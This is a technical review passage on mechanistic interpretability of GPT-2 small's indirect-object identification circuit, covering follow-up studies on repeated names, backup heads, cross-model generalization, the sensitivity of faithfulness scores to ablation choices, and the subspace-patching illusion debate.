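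The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. The position signal has the larger effect. Changing the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name and keeping its position did less than 8 per cent as much. The heads therefore carry out the algorithm's step of removing the duplicated name mostly by steering attention away from a particular position in the sentence.

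### Gaps that the authors found

Wang and colleagues scored the full circuit of 26 heads, which had a faithfulness of 87 per cent, and a smaller one of 13 heads with no backup or negative heads. The smaller circuit's average logit difference was closer to the full model's, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. But it did worse on completeness, which is the main reason to prefer the larger one. Both circuits leave out the MLP layers, which ran normally throughout. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task with all of them removed.

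Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the paper, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, the stricter method that Redwood Research had used on induction heads. With the MLP layers left free, as in the paper, the model kept about 50 per cent of its logit difference. With only direct interactions allowed between the heads inside the circuit, it kept 22 per cent. The results varied so much between prompts that the standard deviations were larger than the averages. Some of the fall from 87 per cent comes from the harsher ablation, and some from testing individual paths rather than whole heads. Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as he had thought, but that the scores were not low enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, and that many other paths also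 matter, though nobody knows how to describe them briefly.

The 2022 paper also contains the first sign of a problem with the algorithm. If the model relies on detecting duplicates, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. In control prompts, where the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not alone cause the errors.

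"Interpretability in the Wild" presented this as an attack suggested by knowledge of the circuit, and the attack worked. But the algorithm predicts a larger failure. It removes both names and has none left to output, so the model should have no preference between them. The model still preferred the correct name about three times in four.

### When both names occur twice

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed this up by running the circuit, as well as the model, on such prompts. Their DoubleIO prompts (IO for indirect object) repeat the right name once, for example by putting "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to". Their TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary. They used 200 prompts of each kind:

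| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

A logit difference of 2.118 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John", and 1.227 makes it more than three times as probable. The model can therefore do a task that the algorithm cannot, though it does worse with each extra "Mary". The circuit's score hardly drops, and on the TripleIO prompts it is more than twice that of the model the circuit is supposed to explain.

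Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to an effect they call S2 hacking, after S2, their label for the second occurrence of the subject. The circuit consists of heads at particular positions, and it includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". This restriction loses nothing in the original prompts, where no other name occurs twice. In a DoubleIO prompt, the same heads also detect a repetition at the second "Mary", but the test of the circuit replaces their output there with an average because that position lies outside the circuit. This ablation removes the signal against "Mary" and leaves only the one against "John", so the S-inhibition heads suppress "John" and the name movers copy "Mary".

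The attention patterns support this. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 also treat the two names about equally in the full model and favour "John" in the circuit.

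S2 hacking explains the circuit's success but not the model's. The other three S-inhibition heads attend more to the second "John" even in the full model, which probably accounts for much of its success, but the paper does not establish why. It found that the model does better when Mary is the first name in the prompt, and proposed that the model distinguishes between the duplicates at previous-token head 2.2, which attends mainly to whichever name comes first. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the circuit, because when Mary comes first, the head should strengthen the signal that "Mary" is a repeat and so make the right answer less likely. A simple rule like "suppress the most recent name" would give the right answer on all these prompts, but it would not explain why extra mentions of Mary lower the score.

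### Does the circuit generalize?

Nainani and colleagues concluded that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. The faithfulness scores do not support this, since they are well above 1. Their evidence comes instead from the new circuits they built for the two kinds of prompt. Both circuits contained all 26 original heads. The original circuit had 110 edges, the DoubleIO circuit 120 and the TripleIO circuit 130, so the original edges made up 92 and 85 per cent of the edges in the new circuits. With the extra edges, which carry information from the repeated "Mary", the new circuits' logit differences were 77 and 79 per cent of the model's.

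The team started from the original circuit and only added to it, so the 100 per cent overlap in nodes and edges was guaranteed. They also ran path patching afresh across all the model's heads, and at each stage the same name movers, S-inhibition heads and earlier heads had the largest effects. This is evidence that the model uses these heads on the new prompts, but it covers only five of the seven classes of head. The ten backup and negative heads count towards the 100 per cent only because they were in the starting circuit.

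A fairer test would build a circuit from scratch for each type of prompt and then try it on the other types. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) did this for DoubleIO and other prompt types. When edges in GPT-2 small were chosen by ablating them one at a time, the circuit from ordinary prompts scored 0.95 on DoubleIO prompts, compared with 0.92 for the DoubleIO circuit. On ordinary prompts, both circuits scored 0.94. These results support Nainani and colleagues better than their own overlap figures do, but the circuits are much larger, at 5 per cent of the model's 32,491 edges. They also include each of their heads at every position in the text, so they do not exclude the second "Mary". When Rai and colleagues ranked edges with a faster, gradient-based method, the circuit from ordinary prompts still worked on DoubleIO prompts,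 but the DoubleIO circuit failed on ordinary prompts.

The heads therefore generalize, at least in GPT-2 small, to sentences in which both names recur, although the original circuit, which ties them to fixed positions, does not.

### Backup heads and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that take over when all three name movers are removed, and selected the eight that then had the most direct influence on the output. Before the removal, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. They guessed that the model had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They also guessed that the negative name movers hedge its predictions, so that wrong answers are penalised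 less.

In 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues offered a more general account of the negative heads, called copy suppression. A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier word in the text that the model is already about to predict, and lowers its probability. This mechanism applies to any text, whereas the earlier explanation was that the heads hedge about names. It also explains some of the apparent backup. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less, which can look like another component compensating for the loss.

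Negative heads work against the right answer in some models but help produce it in others. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found one active negative head in GPT-2 Medium. It attends only to the second "John" and lowers the logit of that name, which makes it the most important single contributor to the right answer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, similarly found that copy-suppression heads help in the Pythia models. When these heads act, the models already strongly predict both names, and the heads suppress the one that has occurred more often.

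Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extended the idea of a released brake to backup in general. Instead of deleting a component, they turned its signal down gradually and measured what each later component contributed to the answer. They found a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal carries no information about the answer, and −1 when it points to the opposite answer. The term *own* is what the later component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it depends on the signal. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal fades. For example, with invented values of 0.2 for *own* and −0.3 for γ, the component contributes −0.1 in the intact model, slightly against the right answer, and +0.2 when λ is 0. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but a researcher who only compared the two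 would think that a backup had switched on.

Most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from a true-or-false task in four larger models. In GPT-2 small they tested ten heads from the name circuit, and seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. They take this to mean that the reported backup was already present as opposition in the intact model, but the slope alone does not show that. If *own* were 0.5 in the example, the head would contribute +0.2 in the intact model and would be helping from the start. This fits the four backup heads that resembled name movers before anything was removed. The other three heads tested also did not fit the rule. It is well established that other heads compensate for the name movers, but it is undecided whether all of them were already acting as opposition in the intact model.

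### Larger models and later checkpoints

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 Medium and suspected that its behaviour was more complex, because some heads that influenced the output did not attend to either name. Merullo and colleagues carried out the full analysis and found all the original types of component, apart from the change in the negative head. They then compared the circuit with the one for a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads in each circuit, 25 (78 per cent) were the same. In the colour task, heads that point to the right object replace the S-inhibition heads, which are active but send a signal too diffuse to be useful. Adjusting four heads so that the circuit worked more as it does with names raised accuracy on colours from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. Because this changed behaviour on a second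 task as predicted, it is strong evidence that the description of these heads is at least partly correct.

Tigges and colleagues followed the circuit through training in Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost roles. In the smallest model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while others took over. The algorithm's steps were more stable. For each step, the team divided the effect of ablating heads of the expected type by the effect of ablating every head that could have played that part. The ratio was over 70 per cent for the last step, where the expected types were name movers and copy-suppression heads, and generally above 50 per cent for the earlier steps. These ratios stayed fairly stable through training and were similar across model sizes, although the 160-million-parameter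 model had no duplicate-token heads and relied on induction heads alone.

This shows that the models keep using the same types of head in the same order. Tigges and colleagues call that a stable algorithm, but they used only prompts that repeat the subject and no other name. A model that followed the three steps exactly would have scored the same as one whose behavior merely resembled them on those prompts.

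There is less evidence from other model families. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found a small set of directions in model activity that controls the choice of name in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It did not examine which heads produce this activity. Intervening on these directions reversed the answer in all six models. After the analysis removed differences due to the task and the sentence template, the leading correlation between the sets in different models averaged 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. This suggests that the models share a representation, but different circuits could produce it.

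*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared the Pythia family with Qwen2.5, in which groups of heads share some of their weights. Removing 80 per cent of the preference for the right name required ablating two to five heads in Pythia but only one in each Qwen2.5 model. Venkatesh concludes that sharing weights concentrates the circuit. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, however, the critical head is in the first layer, and ablating that layer also removed almost all recall of facts. The model may therefore need this head for everything. The study's control, ablating a random head in a middle layer, cannot rule this out. The study also did not test whether Qwen2.5 has name movers or S-inhibition heads.

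### The same task in different sentences

Transfer between kinds of sentence has been harder than transfer between models. Rai and colleagues wrote seven variants of the task, including a passive version, one with three people, and one that replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They built a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed from the original one in a single respect. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

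| Model | Both directions work | One works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

These counts come from the gradient-based method, and in GPT-2 small several of its circuits explained little more than half the model's behaviour on their own variant. A weak circuit can fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to the model. The direct ablations are a useful check because they gave much better circuits. Transfer between names and letters still failed in both directions, with scores of 0.62 and 0.65, compared with 0.90 and 0.94 for the variants' own circuits. The letter prompts end in "Person", which has already occurred three times in the sentence, so they may well involve ordinary induction in a way that the name prompts do not.

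The order of the names also affected scores under direct ablation. A circuit built from prompts that mention the correct name first ("Mary and John … John") scored 0.54 on prompts that mention it second ("John and Mary … John"), where the local circuit scored 0.94. A circuit built from the second kind of prompt showed no loss on the first kind.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding the signals that each head's attention depends on, then the signals behind those, and so on back towards the input. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names, regardless of the wording. In Pythia-160M, the wording mattered more. Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups, but the signals that guide it in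 one group point in a partly opposite direction to those in the other.

When the right name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, which is why name mover 9.9 attends to it. When the right name comes first, this cannot work, and the circuit relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. If the labels given to these signals are accurate, GPT-2 small sometimes selects the right name directly, as well as eliminating the wrong one. The labels warrant some caution, because a language model both wrote them and judged their fit, and only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their labels were meaningful. The grouping by name order does not depend on the labels, and it agrees with what Rai and colleagues found by other means.

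### Separate verdicts on the heads and the algorithm

The circuit's main components (the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them) work in GPT-2 small as Wang and colleagues described, and the same types of head recur in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia. Copy suppression has replaced the original account of the negative heads. The claim that the circuit is a fixed set of connections now applies only to sentences in which the subject alone is repeated.

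The results also narrow the claim about the algorithm. Adding a second "Mary" lowers the model's score, so detecting duplicates is part of the mechanism. But the model usually gets the right answer even when the algorithm doesn't produce one, and the order of the names affects how it does so. Nainani and colleagues left open how GPT-2 small chooses between two repeated names, and until that is explained, there is no better algorithm to replace the original.

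## Indirect object identification: how the score depends on the method of measurement

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit keeps 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's performance on indirect objects. That figure depends on the circuit, but also on how they ablated the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues broke an ablation experiment down into six choices:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
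|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons or features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value on another prompt, or noise | Average |
| Positions in the text | All, or particular ones for each component | Particular ones |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Remove |
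| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They then compared seven well-known papers, including ones on the indirect-object circuit, the greater-than circuit and factual recall. No two papers made the same six choices, so their faithfulness scores are not directly comparable.

The last two choices can affect whether a circuit appears sufficient. One test of sufficiency runs the model on a normal prompt and ablates everything outside the circuit, so that information about the prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Another runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's normal activity. The restored information can then spread along connections outside the circuit, and the circuit gets credit for work that other components did.

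### Changing one choice at a time

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges but scored it by ablating nodes. Ablating nodes leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, whether or not the circuit includes it. Miller and colleagues varied the test and found that:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With the text positions that the circuit specifies, the median prompt scored well over 100 per cent.
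- Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score. The drop was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every position, and not only at those the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
- Averaging over more reference prompts raised it. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per sentence template.
- Prompts that mention the right name second scored higher than prompts that mention it first.

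The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher scores. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. The ratio of the averages is 89 per cent. The ratios for the two prompts are 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. A prompt on which the model barely prefers the right name can dominate the average of the ratios, and in the real data a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

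The test with edges and specified positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. A median well above 100 per cent suggests that their list of edges leaves out connections that suppress the right answer. Miller and colleagues point out that a team that had seen such a score might have chosen different edges. The result means that 87 per cent is the score for one combination of choices, not a fixed property of the circuit, but it doesn't show that the heads are wrong.

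### Two other circuits and a compiled model

The method of measurement also affected the score of a circuit that Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had found in a four-layer model without MLP layers. The circuit predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. They had specified its edges and text positions, but they ignored the positions when scoring it and, like Wang and colleagues, scored nodes rather than edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit scored much higher if they replaced the edges' values with averages than with values from another prompt. It scored low in the tests that respected the positions, which suggested that important computation happens at positions the circuit leaves out.

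A circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When the whole model was ablated to average values, accuracy was about 33 per cent, the same as guessing. When the replacement values came from another prompt, accuracy was zero for both the fully ablated model and the circuit. The other prompt always named a player of a different sport, so its values pushed the model towards a wrong answer. This result does not contradict Neel Nanda and colleagues, who published the circuit, because they wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

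Miller and colleagues also tested models whose algorithm they knew, because a program called Tracr had compiled it into the weights. One such model outputs the fraction of letters so far that are x. One of its edges carries only the position of each letter, which is the same in every prompt. Resample ablation, which substitutes a value from another prompt, therefore changes nothing. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the edge belongs to the correct circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier team had tested three automated search methods, all based on resampling, against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and the methods appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that resampling requires, and adapted the two methods that operated on nodes to operate on edges, as the third already did. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

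### Why replacement values disagree

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablating a component can harm a model's performance. Ablation deletes the information the component carried about the prompt, and the effect of this loss is what researchers want to measure. But the replacement value can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A value from another prompt may point to the wrong name, and zero may be a value that never occurred in training.

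To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's activity with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E_x [ L(M_A(x, a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M_A(x, a) is its output with component A fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best fixed value of a, because an average over several values cannot be lower than the result for the best one. Any extra damage from another such method is therefore spoofing.

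Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from carefully matched prompts, which differ only in the names:

| Replacement | Least possible damage, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
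| Value from another prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, then, almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation comes from spoofing. Zero ablation also gives a noticeably different ranking of the components by importance.

How well the published circuit compares with other circuits depends on the type of ablation. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 per cent lower than the hand-built one. With the other methods, automated search found circuits that had fewer edges and a loss 84 to 85 per cent lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because a circuit studied so carefully probably contains the important components. That may be true, but the smaller gap can't then also be used as evidence for the circuit, because their argument assumes that the circuit is right.

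### Thousands of defensible analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied many of these choices together. Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the plan before collecting the results, and varied seven choices: the quantity that guides the search, the type of ablation, the source of corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Differences between the resulting circuits would matter in practice because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit is little use as documentation if a second competent analyst would have reported something else.

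One of the search options crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced one. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement giving the layers where it mainly lies (early, middle or late) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two combinations drawn at random produce different statements:

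F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

where n_c is the number of combinations that produce statement c and N is 7,561. The flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The commonest statement, with 41.1 per cent of the total, was that the circuit is distributed and lies in the early layers. The next, with 28.5 per cent, was that it is sparse and lies in the late layers. The median pair of circuits had only 4 per cent of their edges in common.

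Differences in circuit size explain much of the low overlap. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined, so a circuit of 10 edges can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1 per cent. Given the circuit sizes the study reports, the median overlap would be only 5 per cent even if every larger circuit contained every smaller one. The observed figure of 4 per cent is therefore very weak evidence that the circuits are different.

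This objection affects the flip rate less. When Mahale removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, and compared circuits of the same size, the rate fell to 27.1 per cent, still above the 20 per cent that Mahale had set in advance as the threshold for instability. Random sets of edges of the same size had a rate of 38.2 per cent, so the search methods do find something real about the model. Fixing any single choice would not have solved the problem. The metric had the largest effect, but using the same metric throughout still left a rate of 59.4 per cent with size included.

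The study covers one model and one task, with a replication on Pythia-160M planned. Its results also depend on how Mahale chose to translate circuits into statements. Moving the boundaries between size classes changed the main flip rate only slightly, to between 70 and 77 per cent. But sorting circuits into "mostly early" and "mostly late" can turn a small difference into opposite statements. The statements also don't describe the algorithm, so two analysts could disagree about the layers while both describing name movers and S-inhibition heads.

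### Several good circuits, or a weak test

This kind of disagreement has two possible explanations. The model may contain several circuits that account for its behaviour equally well, with each search finding one of them, or the tests may give high scores to circuits that do not account for it.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed that several explanations of the same network can meet the same criteria. The researchers call an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Many parts of that network reproduced the function perfectly by themselves, and a single part allowed several consistent accounts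 of what its neurons compute. The researchers also started from two different algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both matched its internal activity perfectly, in more than one place. The researchers note that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control the network, but that anyone who wants to understand it may need stricter criteria.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports something similar in language models. The team extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated text from five Pythia models, varying only how common the prompt tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different edges, but in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most of them shared recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Internal activity from prompts with rare tokens also worked in place of activity from prompts with common ones. To check that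 these tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. The Pythia circuits were different samples of one mechanism. Scoring by nodes would have hidden this, because it kept so many extra edges that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that one model contains several distinct mechanisms for the same task. They searched GPT-2 for indirect-object circuits, with a penalty for reusing edges from circuits already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, produced the right name on every prompt but shared only 96 edges (4.1 per cent of the edges in either circuit). Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

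Those few shared edges weaken the claim. With everything else set to zero, the 11 edges still gave the right name on more than 90 per cent of prompts, and three of them gave it on 86.7 per cent. Removing those three from the discovered circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, close to chance. The circuits therefore seem to share the edges that account for most of their accuracy. Chen and colleagues reply that the three edges are not essential, because they found good circuits without them when they searched one order of names at a time. But with a fixed order, the right name is always the first one or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

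The three-edge circuit also gives a reason for caution about using accuracy as a test. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logits of names in the intact model. In this circuit it receives no signal that could direct its attention, so it probably attends to the whole prompt about equally and lowers "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. The circuit usually gives the right answer, but Wang and colleagues' evidence suggests that the full model reaches it mainly in another way.

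Mahale argues that the searches did not find equivalent circuits, because equivalent circuits should get the same prompts right. Mahale measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, and got 0.015. However, accuracy rose from 51 to 95 per cent with circuit size, and a third of the circuits had only ten edges. Circuits that perform no better than chance are not rival explanations of the model's behaviour. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 among the more accurate circuits. This is better evidence, although circuits that are nearly always right make few errors to compare.

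### When the worse circuit scores higher

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the other explanation. They took pairs of circuits of equal size and computed each circuit's usual faithfulness score, which measures how close its output probabilities are to the model's. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score matches the model's answers less often.

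The researchers first made variants of the published indirect-object circuit by swapping some of its edges for others. Ranking by faithfulness put 6.1 per cent of pairs in the wrong order when the replacement values came from other prompts, 24.7 per cent when they were averages and 19.5 per cent when they were zeros. Misranking was more common among circuits found by four automated search methods on four tasks, at 13.2 to 24.4 per cent even with values from other prompts. In those misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit was usually only slightly worse, by one or two percentage points on average.

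Geng and colleagues suggest that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacement values. They took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, some selection of restored signals corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find the selection and on new ones.

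This is good evidence that faithfulness scores can be misleading, but weaker evidence about which circuit is the real mechanism. Geng and colleagues measured behaviour on new prompts while replacing the rest of the model with values from other prompts, so their standard of comparison has the same kind of distortion. The two measures can also disagree without either being wrong, because a circuit can be closer to the model's probabilities overall and still give more wrong answers where the model is nearly undecided. The repair experiment started only from misranked pairs and tried up to 50 selections for each, so some reversals may have come from disturbing the scores rather than correcting a distortion.

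### Comparing circuits from different graphs

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero. The ten most used heads in each had an overlap of 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests a shared circuit. But many heads had tied scores, and the selection rule took these in numerical order. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Groups of connections had an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from random selection.

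They also extracted three kinds of graph: a compact circuit, a broader one that includes supporting connections, and one chosen to keep the loss below a limit. Within each kind, repeating the extraction or changing how the graph represented attention heads did not change which training method produced the larger circuits. But in the graph with a loss limit, tightening the limit from 0.08 to 0.04 changed that order. Overlap in nodes doesn't guarantee similar function, since *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that circuits with mostly the same nodes as hand-built ones were not always faithful.

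### How to tell the explanations apart

Both explanations could be partly right, but they make different predictions. If several circuits are equivalent, accurate ones should keep agreeing with the model and with each other on prompts that the search did not use, including prompts where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. For indirect objects, a useful test would add mentions of the right name. The three-edge circuit would probably fail this test if it works by counting, because "Mary" would occur at least as often as "John". Researchers would need to ablate edges, compare circuits of similar size, and include a control in which two mechanisms are known to differ, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did.

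If weak tests are the problem, circuits should become more alike as scoring gets stricter. Chen and colleagues found some evidence of this with a search method called Edge Pruning. When circuits only had to get the choice of name right, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 per cent. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the figure rose to 34 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to edges that serve the rest of the output rather than the task. That may be part of it, but a circuit that has to reproduce the whole output also has fewer shortcuts.

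*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) repeats a circuit search on many random subsets of the prompts and keeps only the edges that the search selects consistently. This gives a statistical guarantee that those edges would remain if up to a certain number of prompts changed. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate, which suggests that many of the edges on which searches disagree are unnecessary. But the guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, not to the type of ablation, so a shortcut that works on every subset would still be certified.

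## The dispute over patching a single direction

Wang and colleagues built their circuit from whole attention heads, but a head can carry several kinds of information at once. Their S-inhibition heads, for instance, pass on both a name and a position. Many researchers think that a model stores each variable along its own direction in a layer's activity, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. To test whether a direction stores a variable, they patch only that direction. If the output changes as though the variable had changed, they conclude that the model stores the variable there.

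Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this conclusion does not follow, because the patch can succeed by switching on a pathway the model does not normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepted most of the measurements but disagreed with calling the effect an illusion.

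### How a patch can use an unused pathway

Let *v* be a direction of length 1. Patching it from a source prompt into a target prompt changes the target's activity to

a_patched = a_target + (v·a_source − v·a_target) v

where v·a measures how far the activity extends along *v*. Patching several directions together works in the same way, and the general method is called subspace patching.

The patch can change the output only if the two prompts differ along *v* and moving along *v* affects the output. Makelov and colleagues noticed that *v* can combine two unrelated directions, each of which has only one of these properties.

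Suppose a layer's activity has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the variable, but it affects nothing later in the model. The second determines the output, but it is 0 on every real prompt. The source activity is (−1, 0), the target activity is (1, 0), and *v* is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The component along *v* is −1/√2 for the source and 1/√2 for the target, so the patch adds −√2*v* = (−1, −1) to the target activity, changing it to (0, −1).

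| Direction patched | Activity afterwards | Second coordinate, which sets the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, −1) | −1 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the output, and it does so by producing activity that no real prompt produces. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant.

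They also built a small network that has a working pathway besides these two. It turns an input x into three hidden units (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching the diagonal of the first two units instead gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5, so a researcher could not tell the two patches apart from the outputs alone.

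Misleading directions of this kind can easily arise in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers back to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Information in the residual stream reaches those dimensions whether or not the layer uses it. The layer can also write in almost any direction of the stream, including ones it never writes to on the task. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading direction in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging a signal.

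### The experiment on indirect objects

They tested this on the position signal in the indirect-object circuit, which steers the name movers away from either the first or the second name. They searched for the signal with distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues that uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching it makes the model behave as if the names had swapped places.

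They ran the search at the last word of the prompt, both in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and in the residual stream just after layer 8. Their main measure was the percentage by which a patch lowers the logit difference. If this exceeds 100 per cent, the wrong name has the higher logit on average. Interchange accuracy, in brackets below, is the share of patches that make the model output the other name.

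| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All the activity | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The direction from the search | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

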